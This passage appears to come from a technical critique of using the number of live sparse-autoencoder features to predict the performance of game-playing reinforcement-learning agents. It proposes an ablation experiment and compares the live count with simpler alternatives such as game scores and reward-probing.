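The researchers should run the experiment twice, once with the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and once without it. If a network that has lost most of its features still plays well by using the unreconstructed part, the number of remaining features underestimates what the network uses.

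This experiment would count the features that one network needs, as one SAE divides them. Another network might play equally well with a different number. But if networks that play the same game well needed similar numbers across SAE seeds and widths, and the number differed for other games, this would be much better evidence for a task-specific number than the live count is. If the networks needed only 100 of their 450 live features, the live count would clearly not be the number that the game requires.

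### Uses for a working predictor

DuPlessie suggests that the live count could help gauge some models' effectiveness because it is an objective number. For a Ms. Pac-Man player, the game score is equally objective and much easier to measure. If single-game scores had a standard deviation of 1,000 points, the average of five games would estimate the network's average score with a typical error of about 450 points, roughly the same as predicting it from the live count. Training the SAE took 20,000 games, and the scores from those games already gave a very precise estimate of the network's average.

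A predictor would be more useful where testing an agent is dangerous, unethical or expensive, as it can be in medicine or robotics. Researchers in these fields often train agents on recorded data and must choose one before any has acted in the real world. They could use the same recordings to count an SAE's live features, without running new trials. Effective rank and the number of dead neurons can also be measured this way, but Gulcehre and colleagues considered both unreliable for choosing an agent unless other factors are controlled.

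The count of dead features could also help to choose between networks before a long, expensive training run, but a strong alternative already exists. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how well a simple classifier can predict rewards from a network's internal activity. This measure took little compute, varied little and accurately predicted how the models would rank by average performance after reinforcement learning.

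Performance is also hard to measure when conditions will change after deployment. For image classifiers, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) compares measures on ordinary and corrupted images and argues against relying on any single one for both. If the number of live features predicted performance on the standard version of a game, it would still need a separate test on altered versions.

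All of these uses require knowing where the hump peaks, because a count of 500, for example, is good or bad only in relation to the peak. Finding the peak requires many networks with known scores on the same task. If each task needs its own number of features, as DuPlessie's interpretation implies, a peak found on one task would not apply to another. Researchers would then have to find the peak in a simulator or a safer version of the task, and check that it stays in the same place in the real one.
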